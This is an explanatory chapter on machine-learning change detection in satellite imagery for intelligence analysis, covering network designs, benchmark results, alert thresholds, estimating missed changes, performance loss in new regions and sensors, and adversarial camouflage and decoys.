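Each image first goes through an encoder, which slides small grids of weights across the picture and records how strongly each spot matches them. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns such as roofs or ploughed fields. ResNet-50, a widely used encoder, turns a patch of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 8 by 8 positions, each with 2,048 numbers called features. Both images go through the same weights, so an unchanged roof should produce similar features on both dates, whereas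 separate weights could produce unrelated ones.

The next step compares the features, in the simplest case by subtraction:

d = f(X₂) − f(X₁)

X₁ is the baseline, X₂ is the new image and f is the encoder. This is image differencing with learned features in place of brightness. If the training has worked, sunlit grass and shaded grass have similar features, so d is small, while d is large where soil has replaced grass. Other versions keep the two sets of features side by side, and later layers compare them.

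A decoder then enlarges the coarse grid back to 256 by 256 in stages, adding finer detail from the encoder's early layers. It produces a probability of change for every pixel, and the pixels above a chosen threshold form the change mask. A one-pixel misalignment has little effect on the 8-by-8 grid but affects the early layers much more, so the images still need careful alignment.

### Simple networks against elaborate ones

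Researchers have proposed many refinements to this design. Many use transformers, which relate each part of an image to every other part. In *A Change Detection Reality Check*, Corley, Robinson and Ortiz (2024) tested whether the newer networks were better than U-Net, a general-purpose encoder and decoder from 2015. They used a plain U-Net, which took both images stacked as a single input, and Siamese versions of it. All of these started with encoders already trained on ordinary photographs. Many papers had used networks from 2018 as their simple comparison, but those could not start with pretrained encoders, which made them too easy to beat.

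The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if hit rate and precision are both high. The imaginary airfield system, with its hit rate of 80 percent and precision of 25 percent, has an F1 of 38 percent. In the benchmarks below, each pixel counts as a case.

| Network | F1 on LEVIR-CD (%) | Average F1 on WHU-CD (%) |
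|---|---|---|
| Original Siamese network with subtraction, 2018 | 86.31 | – |
| BIT (transformer) | 89.31 | 72.67 |
| ChangeFormer (transformer) | 91.11 | 75.65 |
| TinyCD | 91.05 | 78.53 |
| ChangerEx | 91.77 | – |
| Plain U-Net | 90.38 | 81.85 |
| Siamese U-Net with subtraction | 90.46 | 82.02 |

On LEVIR-CD, a dataset of 637 pairs of half-metre images, the best of the more elaborate networks beat the Siamese U-Net by 1.3 points. The U-Net's scores come from the best of ten training runs, while the other networks' scores come from their developers' own papers, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

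The result was clearer on WHU-CD, a single pair of very large aerial images. In a popular version of the dataset, a faulty script had put about 85 percent of the test set into the training set, so a network could score well by memorising. Corley and colleagues went back to the original division and trained each network ten times from different random starting points. The Siamese U-Net beat TinyCD by 3.5 points on average, too large a gap to be explained by lucky starting points. They trained every network with the settings that BIT's developers had chosen, which may not have suited the others, although BIT itself came last.

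The comparison covers only two datasets and networks available by early 2024, so a newer design could be better. Still, the results show that a buyer should ask for a comparison with a well-trained U-Net. Corley and colleagues also found that developers often changed the training routine and loss function along with the architecture, so it's impossible to tell which change brought the improvement.

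Neither benchmark comes close to testing relevance in intelligence work. Their labels cover changes to buildings, and in WHU-CD the training and test patches come from the same pair of images. A network could score 82 percent on WHU-CD without being tested on images from another city, another camera or a season missing from its training images.

### Detecting objects and comparing counts

Another approach is to run an object detector on each image separately and compare the totals. A vehicle detector might find 36 vehicles in a motor pool on Monday and 31 on Tuesday. The analyst can easily check this cue by opening both images and looking at the detector's boxes. Labelling training images is also simpler, because people mark vehicles in single images instead of outlining changes between pairs.

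But part of any difference between the counts comes from the detector's own mistakes. Suppose 40 vehicles are present on both days and the detector finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. It finds 36 on average, and the variance of one count is:

np(1 − p) = 40 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.6

Here n is the number of vehicles and p the probability of detecting each. When one count is subtracted from another, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the difference is:

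√(3.6 + 3.6) ≈ 2.7

An apparent fall of five is therefore 1.9 standard deviations from zero. A fall at least that large would occur in about one in 20 comparisons even if no vehicle had moved, so it is weak evidence that any have left. A fall of ten or more would occur by chance once in several thousand comparisons.

With a better detector, one with p = 0.99, the standard deviation would be 0.9 and a fall of five would be strong evidence. Averaging older images helps less. Using the average of ten earlier counts as the baseline, all taken with 40 vehicles present, lowers the standard deviation only from 2.7 to 2.0, because the error in the new count is unchanged. At a real motor pool, routine arrivals and departures would add to the variation.

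The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the detector's errors are independent. If the same four vehicles stand under trees on both days and the detector always finds the other 36, both counts are wrong, though their difference is correct. But if haze on the second day lowers the chance of detecting each vehicle from 0.9 to 0.75, the expected count falls from 36 to 30 even though no vehicles have left. An agency can measure these effects by running the detector repeatedly, in good weather and bad, on sites where people have counted the vehicles.

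Totals also don't show when one type of object replaces another. If 12 lorries leave and 12 missile launchers arrive, the total stays the same, so the system sends a cue only if the detector can tell the two types apart.

### Dating construction from a long series

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called SMART to find activities in long series of images from several satellites, beginning with heavy construction. In IARPA's (2022) account of the programme, its manager, Jack Cooper, said that automated search "won't ever be perfect".

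*Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a team's software receives the outline of a region and a range of dates. The software must find the images itself, outline every construction site larger than 8,000 square metres, and give each site's start and end dates. It must also label each observation as site preparation, active construction or post-construction, and predict when unfinished work will end. The task includes factories, shops, apartment blocks, townhouses and schools, but excludes golf courses, solar farms, standalone roads and land cleared and then abandoned.

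*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the competing systems, built by Kitware, an American software company. The first stage searches the whole region at ten metres per pixel. For each satellite and year, the software takes the median of the images. A neural network then scores how likely each pixel in each yearly image is to show construction. The software keeps each pixel's highest score over the years, marks the pixels that score above 0.375, and outlines the marked areas. It discards areas smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than eight square kilometres.

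To date a site, the software averages the scores inside the outline for each year and drops the years whose average is below 0.3. If a site's averages from 2015 to 2020 were 0.05, 0.10, 0.42, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.12, the software would initially estimate that work ran from 2017 to 2019.

The second stage examines each candidate more closely at two metres per pixel. It uses all available sharp commercial images and the least cloudy picture per month from Sentinel-2, a free European satellite mission. Another network estimates the construction phase on each date. The project's start is the first observation of site preparation, and its end is the last observation of active construction. If neither phase appears, the software rejects the site. This resembles an analyst's routine of scanning a wide area and then zooming in. However, a short project may never reach the second stage, because work visible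 in fewer than half of a year's images can be missing from the median image.

BlackSky, a satellite company, used a different design for the same task. In *Smartflow*, McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) describe one U-Net that processes each image separately and a second that combines the results across time. The network works on sequences of ten images drawn from the beginning, middle and end of a longer series. They illustrate it with sites in Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, and believe it finds construction that people might struggle to see. They give no error rates, and examples picked by a developer are poor evidence of how often a system fails.

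### What the published construction scores show

SMART counts whole sites rather than pixels because an analyst wants to know about a building project, not each square metre of it. Goldberg and colleagues point out that, under this method, software that draws huge, vague outlines can have as good an F1 as software that draws tight ones. The programme therefore also measures what share of the area without relevant construction is covered by false outlines.

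The most detailed public results are in *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024), which used only free images from Sentinel-2 and the American satellite Landsat 8. Its best model had a mean F1 of 43.1 percent over 17 regions. An F1 of 43 percent could mean a hit rate of 80 percent with a precision of about 30 percent, or the reverse, and an analyst would find those two systems very different to use. False outlines covered 2.5 percent of the search area on average, which would be about 25 square kilometres in a region of 1,000.

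F1 varied widely around the average, from zero in the worst region to 71.0 percent in the best. Among five US regions it ranged from 7.6 to 58.7 percent, so a single national figure would be of little use to an analyst responsible for one region. The scores may also overstate performance in new regions, because they appear to come from the 17 regions whose labels the programme gave to the teams for training and validation. The programme held back another eight regions for independent tests.

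Results from the same experiments look far better when measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen construction pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel without construction. The mean AUC was 98.0 percent, and even the region with an F1 of zero had an AUC of 97.8 percent. Nearly all ground contains no construction, so a model can rank most pixels correctly and still flag far more false sites than real ones. A brochure that reported only the AUC would therefore mislead readers about such a system.

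Greenwell and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on the images alone, and it reached 30.5 percent. Adding land-cover maps and other features calculated from the images raised that to 36.0 percent. The 43.1 percent result came from a model they had retrained many times as new data arrived. Retraining therefore contributed about as much to the improvement as the extra features did.

Architecture did matter in one of their comparisons. A transformer that related every piece of every image to every other piece at once had an F1 below 20 percent. When the network related them separately across space, time and sensor, F1 rose to almost 40 percent and the model needed much less memory. Long image series are far bigger inputs than pairs, so an efficient design may help more with them than it did in the tests by Corley and colleagues.

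Kitware reports further progress. Crall and colleagues show that F1 rose over 18 months in both the training regions and the withheld ones, and Kitware says in *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* that its team exceeded its targets for the programme's second phase. It gives no figures there, so outsiders can't tell how high the targets were.

All of these tests allowed the software to look back over years of images. If a model used images from 2021 to work out that construction began in 2018, the result doesn't show that it could have sent a cue in 2018. Goldberg and colleagues listed processing small batches of new images as a task for the programme's next stage, and described this as closer to how people would use the system.

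### New places and missing satellites

An agency will eventually run its model in places and conditions that the training data did not cover. Greenwell and colleagues tested their model on the Onera benchmark, a set of paired Sentinel-2 images of 24 cities. Its F1 score was 8.25 percent without further training and 43.17 percent after a short round of training on Onera's labels.

The model had already been trained on images from the same satellite, but the Onera dataset includes road building and demolition as changes. The model had learned a narrower definition of construction, so it missed most of them. Overall accuracy was about 95 percent both before and after the extra training, because most pixels had not changed and the model classified those correctly both times. A model trained to find barracks might fail in the same way if an agency used it to find trenches, even in the same images.

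Losing the images from one satellite reduced performance less. The model trained only on Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images had an F1 of 38.2 percent with both, 34.7 percent with Landsat 8 alone and 33.4 percent with Sentinel-2 alone. These results are relevant when cloud or a technical fault interrupts one supply of images. They don't show how the model would perform with an unfamiliar sensor, since it had trained on both.

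Lasting change is still hard to detect on farmland. *OPTIMUS* (2025), a comparison of methods for finding such change, reports many failures where towns were spreading into fields and permanent construction overlapped with the yearly crop cycle. One tested model tended to return an entirely black map when the signal was weak or scattered, which an analyst could easily take to mean that nothing had changed.

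### Describing a change in words

Vision-language models, which combine image analysis with a language model, can describe a change in a sentence instead of only marking it on a mask. Liu and colleagues divide the usual captioning process into three steps. An encoder with shared weights extracts features from each image, a second module combines these features and emphasises the differences, and a language model turns the result into words. In question answering, a related task, the user might ask whether a new building has appeared beside the runway. In change grounding, the user types a description and the model outlines the matching changes.

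In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned SMART's labels into training data for such a model. They cut out 21,837 Sentinel-2 images of construction sites and attached three questions to each, about the construction's type, phase and location. They then paired images of the same site from different dates to make about 2.3 million examples, with questions about what had changed or which image came first.

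The model can learn less than that number suggests, because the whole collection covers only 730 sites. A site with 250 images yields 31,125 pairs, all showing the same piece of ground. If pairs from one site appeared in both the training and the test data, the model could recognise the place instead of detecting the change, so a fair test has to keep all of a site's pairs in one set or the other.

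The phases are also unevenly represented. Of the images labelled with one of the four phases, 65 percent show active construction, so a model that always gave this answer would look moderately competent. Ramirez and colleagues present the dataset and a way of training on it, but do not report final test results. Their language model has seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so its eventual score would not show how well larger models can answer the same questions.

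*ChangeQuery* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards conflict monitoring. The model compares an optical image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it, so cloud and smoke need not delay the assessment. Its dataset has roughly 70,000 image pairs from 15 events, including earthquakes, floods, two explosions and two armed conflicts. Users can ask how many buildings in an area are damaged, or request a summary. Sun and colleagues report that the model outperformed both general vision-language models and ones built for satellite images.

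A program generated the training answers by counting and locating the damaged buildings in each mask, then using those statistics to produce descriptions averaging 571 words. This ties the text to measured damage, which should make the model less likely to invent details. But a model that matches these descriptions may still disagree with an experienced analyst, and two conflict zones are a narrow basis for expecting good results in a third.

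A caption can also go beyond what the image supports. Ramirez and colleagues give "this completed building is likely a data center" as an example of the output they want. The building may be visible, but its purpose is an inference, and the sentence presents both with the same fluency. In earlier work on radar images of vehicles, the same group had trouble with a model that invented text. An analyst can check a mask by looking at the marked area, but she has to test each statement in a caption separately, and some may concern things that no overhead image could show.

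### What labels cost

Every design described here depends on labels, at least for testing, and good labels take a lot of work to produce. For its main dataset, the SMART programme labelled the full history of phases at 1,174 construction sites. Annotators had to search more than seven and a half years of images, because official construction records were often incomplete or unavailable. The dataset contains over 59,000 observations labelled with a phase. At two minutes each, labelling them would take one person about a year of full-time work, not counting the time needed to find the sites and draw their boundaries.

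People also disagree about labels. When two groups of annotators labelled the same 50 sites, Goldberg and colleagues found substantial but not perfect agreement on average. They had wanted more phases, but merged them into broader ones when annotators could not reliably tell them apart in the available images. They also doubted afterwards whether dividing sites into separately labelled parts had been worthwhile, since it slowed the work considerably. To get more examples, the programme labelled another 28,500 sites with only start and end dates, accepting somewhat less accurate labels to cover a much larger area.

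Training a model requires examples of irrelevant change as much as examples of relevant change. The programme labelled 516 negative sites, such as golf courses and solar farms. Without them, a model could learn to treat any large patch of fresh soil as construction. The negatives that look most like the target are the most useful. An agency can collect them from cues that analysts have rejected, but a collection built only from cues leaves out any changes the system missed.

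Some targets are too rare for anyone to collect a thousand examples. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained networks with fewer than 100 positive examples, all in China. The best network reached an average accuracy of 98.2 percent. The result is encouraging, but these missile sites are fixed installations. A mobile launcher under a camouflage net gives a network much less to learn from, and an adversary can change how it looks.

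Secrecy adds to the cost of labelling. SMART's annotators could look for construction in Google Earth, two outside companies helped with the labelling, and IARPA has made the labels public. When the images are classified, everyone involved needs a security clearance, and the people best able to recognise a rare weapon are often the analysts whose time the agency is trying to save. A list of labelled targets could also reveal what the agency is looking for and how much detail its satellites can capture. Training on commercial images avoids most of these problems, but the model then has to work on images from a sensor it wasn't trained on.

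Even public labels are of little use without the images they describe. Ramirez and colleagues could retrieve only 88 percent of the Sentinel-2 observations in SMART's records, because some older references no longer matched an image in public catalogues. The sharper commercial images require separate licences.

Foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge collections of images, often without labels. They may reduce the number of labeled examples a developer needs for a particular task. *WATCH* (2026), an archaeological project unrelated to Kitware's system of the same name, used such features to find the month in which somebody disturbed a site. The best method that needed no labels for training identified the exact month in 55 percent of cases. With features from a different foundation model, 92.5 percent of the dates were within three months. Simpler, hand-designed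 features remained competitive, especially for finding the exact month.

The researchers had only 117 sites with a known month of disturbance. If they tested on all of them, the 55 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. They say the most pressing need is more labelled sites, both to evaluate the system and to train it.

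## Setting the alert threshold and counting what is missed

Lowering the alert threshold catches more real changes but also produces more false cues. The number of extra false cues depends partly on the model and partly on how rare real changes are.

Suppose an agency compares 20,000 pairs of images a day, of which 100 contain a relevant change. At a threshold that gives a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, its system flags 90 of the changed pairs and 995 of the 19,900 unchanged ones. Only 8 percent of these 1,085 cues are real. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about 36 hours, more than four analysts can do in a shift.

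At a higher threshold, the same system has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. It sends about 170 cues, of which 41 percent mark real changes, and the review takes under six hours. But it misses 30 changes a day instead of 10. The lower threshold finds 20 more changes but sends about 900 more false cues, so each extra change takes an hour and a half of extra work.

The base rate affects precision as strongly as the model does:

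precision = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. A vendor who tests the system at the lower threshold on a dataset in which half the pairs contain a change will measure a precision of 95 percent. At the agency, where one pair in 200 contains a change, the same model at the same threshold has a precision of 8 percent. If real changes were ten times rarer, precision would be under 1 percent.

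Overall accuracy is a poor guide when changes are rare. *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, a NASA textbook chapter (Olofsson, 2025), describes a map that is 98 percent accurate but useless because it leaves out all the forest loss. At this agency, a change detector that never sent a cue would be 99.5 percent accurate.

The number of available analysts matters too. Two people working eight hours each can open 480 cues. If they work through the 1,085 cues in order of arrival, they will find about 40 real changes, compared with 70 at the higher threshold, which would also leave them time to spare. Sorting the queue by score avoids most of this loss, because they open the 170 strongest cues first.

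### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, gives a rule for placing the threshold. It uses the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more common a given score is among changed pairs than among unchanged ones. The system should send a cue when:

L > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The odds that a pair with a given score contains a real change are L × p / (1 − p). Sending a cue is worthwhile if those odds, multiplied by the loss from a miss, exceed the loss from a false alarm. Rearranging that condition gives the rule.

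At the agency, the share of image pairs that have changed, p, is 1 in 200, so (1 − p) / p is 199. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the system should alert only when a score is at least 199 times as common among changed pairs as among unchanged pairs. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a ratio of about 2 is enough.

To work out how many cues this means, one has to know how the scores are spread. Suppose that the scores of unchanged pairs form a bell curve centred on 0 and those of changed pairs form one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. This closely resembles the invented system, since a threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a hit rate of 91 percent. For a score x, the likelihood ratio is then e^(3x − 4.5), and the rule gives these results:

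| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Cues a day | Real changes found | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 194 | 69 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 923 | 90 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 3,443 | 98 | 115 |

The last eight changes take 84 hours to find. That is reasonable if missing a change is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which take an analyst 33 hours to check at two minutes each. An agency watching for preparations for an attack would willingly spend the 84 hours, because missile launchers may have left by the next image. An agency updating maps probably would not, because a warehouse missed this quarter will still be standing next quarter and can be detected then.

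The map agency can catch the missed warehouse later only if it keeps the old baseline. If it replaces the baseline with the newest image each quarter, the warehouse will appear in both images from then on, and no comparison will flag it.

Developers can also train a detector to err toward false alarms rather than misses. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) describes training a damage detector with a three-pixel margin around each building. The detector found more of the damaged buildings but marked their pixels less precisely. The researchers wanted this trade-off because it reduced the chance of overlooking damage.

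Base rates also differ between sites. At a port where one image pair in 20 contains a relevant change, (1 − p) / p is 19. In an empty desert it might be 2,000, so the rule sets a much higher threshold there. This saves a lot of work, but surprises are by definition events the agency thought unlikely, and the rule will filter them out unless the agency gives a large weight to missing them.

A network's raw score can't be read directly as the probability of a change. Gonthier notes that deep networks are often overconfident and lack reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, which can limit their use for very rare changes. Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of training examples. If half the training pairs contained a change, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that mix, or a likelihood ratio of 9. At the agency, where changes are much rarer, a pair with that score has only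 a 4 percent chance of containing a real change. Before choosing a threshold, the operators should collect a few hundred pairs with similar scores and count how many contain a real change.

### Looking for misses among uncued images

The hit rate used so far is an assumption. When the system is in use, the agency knows that its analysts confirmed 90 cues today, but it doesn't know whether there were 100 real changes or 200. Any changes the system missed are among the 18,915 pairs that produced no cue, and checking them all would take 630 hours.

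As a shortcut, the agency could check 300 uncued pairs at random in ten hours, but that sample is too small to estimate the hit rate precisely. Suppose the checkers find no missed changes. If a share m of uncued pairs contain a missed change, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − m)^300. This falls to 5 percent when m is about 1 percent, so the agency can be 95 percent confident only that m is no higher than that. One percent of the 18,915 uncued pairs is 189 missed changes, which exceeds the total number of real changes in the example. The hit rate could therefore be anywhere from 32 to 100 percent.

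With ten actual misses, a sample of 300 will contain none of them about 85 percent of the time. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes the same problem in estimating rare false positives, where a small random sample often contains none and the estimate comes out as zero. If the checkers do find one miss, it represents 63 missed pairs, and the estimated hit rate drops from 100 to 59 percent, when the true rate is 90 percent.

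Lawyers and librarians who search large document collections have the same difficulty. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains the standard approach: sample both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, estimate how many relevant ones each group contains, and divide the retrieved relevant documents by the total relevant documents. The result is biased because it is a ratio of estimates. In the airfield agency's case, the estimates from samples of 300 would average about 94 percent, making the system look slightly better than it is.

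Pooling samples over time narrows the estimate. After 20 days of checking 300 pairs a day, the agency would expect to have found about three misses. Three misses in 6,000 pairs implies between 2 and 28 misses a day, and a hit rate between 76 and 98 percent. That estimate is usable, but it takes 200 hours of checking and assumes that neither the system nor the world changed during the 20 days.

The checkers also have to be better than the software. Olofsson requires this, and suggests using sharper images than the ones behind the map or a more careful process. If a hurried checker wrongly reports a change in one of every 500 unchanged pairs, a full check of the uncued pairs would produce 38 false misses and at most ten real ones. A second person should therefore look at every apparent miss before anyone counts it.

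Some countries are paid for reducing deforestation. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* explains that missed clearings in a large area mapped as stable forest can prevent payment by making it impossible to show a reduction with statistical confidence.

### Sampling by score, planted changes and independent reports

Checking more of the pairs that nearly produced a cue makes better use of the checkers' time. The agency divides the uncued pairs into bands by score, checks a random sample from each, and scales each result up to the size of its band. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how many forbidden comments a website has failed to remove. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people make the final decision on each sampled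 comment.

For rare changes, that loss of precision can be severe. Suppose 915 uncued pairs scored just below the threshold, and six of the ten misses are among them. Checking all 915 takes 30 hours and finds all six. The other four are among 18,000 pairs with low scores. A random sample of 300 from those will usually find nothing, a result that is again consistent with up to 180 misses. Sampling by score gives a good count of the misses just below the threshold but little information about changes the model gave low scores. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found very few methods designed for very rare categories and a very small labelling budget.

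Distance from mapped change can also help define the bands. Olofsson reports that missed deforestation usually lies close to mapped deforestation, so researchers have put a buffer around the mapped clearings and sampled it separately. A miss found in the small buffer then carries much less weight than one found by sampling the whole forest. This would work for an expanding barracks, but a new missile site may be far from any earlier change.

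Another remedy is to plant known changes in the stream of images and count how many produce cues. The agency can reuse pairs from confirmed past cases or insert simulated objects into new images. Gonthier mentions simulation as a way to produce synthetic data for evaluating change detection. If the system flags 90 of 100 planted changes, the hit rate for changes of that kind is probably between 83 and 94 percent. Someone has to make sure that planted changes don't end up in intelligence reports.

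But the result applies only to changes like the planted ones. Past confirmed cases tend to be easy to detect, because they are the ones somebody found. A pasted vehicle may have a slightly wrong shadow or an unnaturally sharp edge, so the software could detect it but miss a real vehicle in the same place.

The agency can also compare its cues with changes it learned about from other sources, such as people on the ground, intercepted communications or another satellite. If an independent source lists 40 changes and the system flagged 32 of them, the estimated hit rate is 80 percent. This method can expose a type of change that nobody thought to plant.

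The comparison overstates the system's hit rate if both sources notice the same conspicuous changes. If 60 of the day's 100 changes are in the open, and the system flags 95 percent of them but only half of the 40 hidden ones, its true hit rate is 77 percent. But if people on the ground report 30 of the open changes and four of the hidden ones, the system will have flagged about 90 percent of the changes they report. The comparison is even worse if the agency sent the second satellite only to places where the first had produced a cue, because the list can then contain few changes that the system missed.

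Planted changes take little effort and quickly show when something has broken, while sampling by score is better for estimating the hit rate over a month. Both need people to keep looking at images without cues. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, instead wants machines to make the first pass, with manual scanning reserved for cases that analysts can justify. That is sensible for clearing the daily workload, but unless the agency counts random checks as justified, it will lose its main way to find out what the machines miss. Gonthier lists "no-change detection", or establishing that a place has stayed the same, as a problem that researchers have not yet studied.

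### New places, seasons and sensors

An agency may measure a hit rate of 90 percent in a careful test and get a much lower rate in service. The clearest recent measurement of this drop comes from the BRIGHT Challenge, a 2026 competition in mapping damaged buildings. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. Each team's software had to compare an optical image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it, outline every building, and label it intact, damaged or destroyed.

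The organisers scored the teams twice, first on withheld images from the same 14 disasters that supplied the training data, then on images from two new disasters, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when software finds buildings, outlines them well and labels them correctly. The team that led on the familiar disasters fell from 0.513 to 0.069 on the new ones, where the eventual winner scored only 0.182.

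The ranking changed almost as much as the scores. The correlation between the two rounds' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer who tested the products on familiar places would have learned little about which would work best in the next crisis.

A system that only flags places to check would probably lose less accuracy, because grading damage and drawing outlines are harder tasks. The teams could also submit up to 20 entries a day in the first round, which let them tune their software to that round's disasters. But the score of the organisers' own simple model, which was not competing, also fell, from 0.184 to 0.021.

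Results for building change in different countries are more mixed. In *FOTBCD*, Moubane (2026) trained the same network separately on aerial or satellite images from France, Texas and Christchurch, New Zealand, then tested each version in all three places. The table gives the area where predicted and real change overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Training images | Tested in France | Tested in Texas | Tested in Christchurch |
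|---|---|---|---|
| France, 25 departments | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Texas | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Christchurch | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Moubane, whose company licenses a larger version of the French dataset, concludes that training on varied places helps a model cope with new ones. In Texas, however, the model trained on a single New Zealand city did almost as well as the local one, while the model trained on 25 French departments did badly. It is safer to conclude that nobody can predict which models will transfer from where their training data comes from, so an agency has to test them in each new region.

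Other recent comparisons also found that large losses are common. In *ChangeT³*, Niranjan, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on an extended version of the Texas images. Both scored an F1 of about 80 percent there and failed on three other datasets. The 80 percent is slightly high, because the standard release of the Texas data uses the same images to choose the best version of a model and to test it. *AdaptOVCD* (2026) also found severe losses when ordinary trained models moved to another dataset. Its own method needs no training on change labels and uses a typed description of what to look for. Its F1 ranged from 59 to 77 percent over four datasets, which is lower than a good local model's but much steadier.

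A more complex network can make the problem worse. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, the network that did best on a standard damage test generalised poorly to disasters missing from its training data. A network with less capacity did better on those disasters. The researchers suspect that the first network had memorised details of particular places and that the second could not do so.

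A new sensor causes similar problems. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) tested large pretrained models on spectral bands absent from their training for the task. Performance fell substantially when the new images contained extra bands, and much further when none of the bands matched. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance also dropped when image resolution was higher or lower than in training. The same paper found only two formally documented cases of responders using satellite damage models in real disasters, so most of the evidence on decline comes from benchmarks.

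A model can also work well in a new location. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a model for drone images that had run into problems during Hurricane Debby. In a later exercise it worked on two flights in Missouri, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the different terrain to cause difficulty. However, the exercise included little real damage for the model to find, and recognising intact buildings is easier than recognising damaged ones.

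Older battlefield figures show how season affects accuracy. According to Bloomberg figures cited in the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Project Maven's AI did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. Lawfare reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both reports describe object recognition some years ago, and today's models are much better, but a model with good average accuracy can still perform poorly in winter.

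Even a small shift in the scores can substantially change a threshold's error rates. In the bell-curve example, suppose the first snow raises every score by half a standard deviation because all the images differ more from their baselines. With the threshold still at 1.645, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to nearly 13 percent, and the agency gets about 2,500 false cues a day instead of 995. The winning team in the BRIGHT Challenge adjusted its thresholds to each scene, which helps with shifts like this but not when the model's scores no longer separate real changes from other differences.

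A falling hit rate is much harder to notice. If it dropped from 90 to 45 percent, the agency's daily total would go from 1,085 cues to 1,040, well within ordinary variation. Analysts would confirm 45 changes a day instead of 90, but the decline could also mean that less was happening on the ground. Tests before deployment, such as those NGA uses to accredit models, can't show a later drop either, because they measure the system only on the day of the test.

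### Altered equipment, camouflage and decoys

An adversary may deliberately try to defeat the software. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed collection of images can quickly become obsolete as opponents modify their equipment and practise deception. The problem is worst when the system must tell similar vehicles apart, such as a T-72 tank from a T-90. An added cage or new armour can affect such a system more than one that only has to find tanks.

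*Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes Russian military vehicles painted with bold stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the striped vehicles no longer resemble the images used to train the drones' classifier. He expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life". Developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the paint.

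Stripes that disrupt detection by a drone may not be visible in satellite images with half-metre pixels, and they would hardly affect an image comparison that flags any new object in a field. They have more effect on detectors that count vehicles of a particular type.

Few measurements exist of how well such disguises work. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printed patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats against cameras that watch for ships. Patches designed with full access to the detection model hid the boat in 18 percent of images for a small model and 23 percent for a large one. Patches designed with partial knowledge hid it in 18 to 29 percent, but those used against a different type of model than they were designed for hid it in only 5 to 8 percent. No patch made the software label a hostile boat as harmless in 420 attempts.

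The 18 percent figure comes from six of 33 images, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 34 percent. Still, the weaker effect on an unfamiliar model gives agencies a reason to keep their models secret and to run two different kinds of model. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by as much as 22 percentage points, which suggests that a disguise could do the most harm when conditions are already poor.

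Some measures alter the equipment itself. In 2023 satellite images showed tyres lying on the wings of Russian bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that identify a target by matching it to a stored image. The same trick could cause software that counts aircraft to miss a bomber, which would lower the count by one and might trigger a cue that the aircraft had left.

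Decoys have the opposite effect. The War Zone also describes bomber shapes that Russians painted on the ground at an air base, possibly to mislead missile guidance. A painted bomber changes the pixels in an optical image, so a program comparing such images may well produce a cue. The analyst can check the cue against shadows and radar, because flat paint casts no shadow and should hardly alter a radar echo.

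Good decoys take longer to reject than shadows. If an adversary set out 200 decoys that crossed the agency's threshold and each took ten minutes to dismiss, the analysts would have 33 more hours of work, almost doubling their load. The operators would be tempted to raise the threshold, which would make the system miss more real equipment.

### Retraining on reviewed cues

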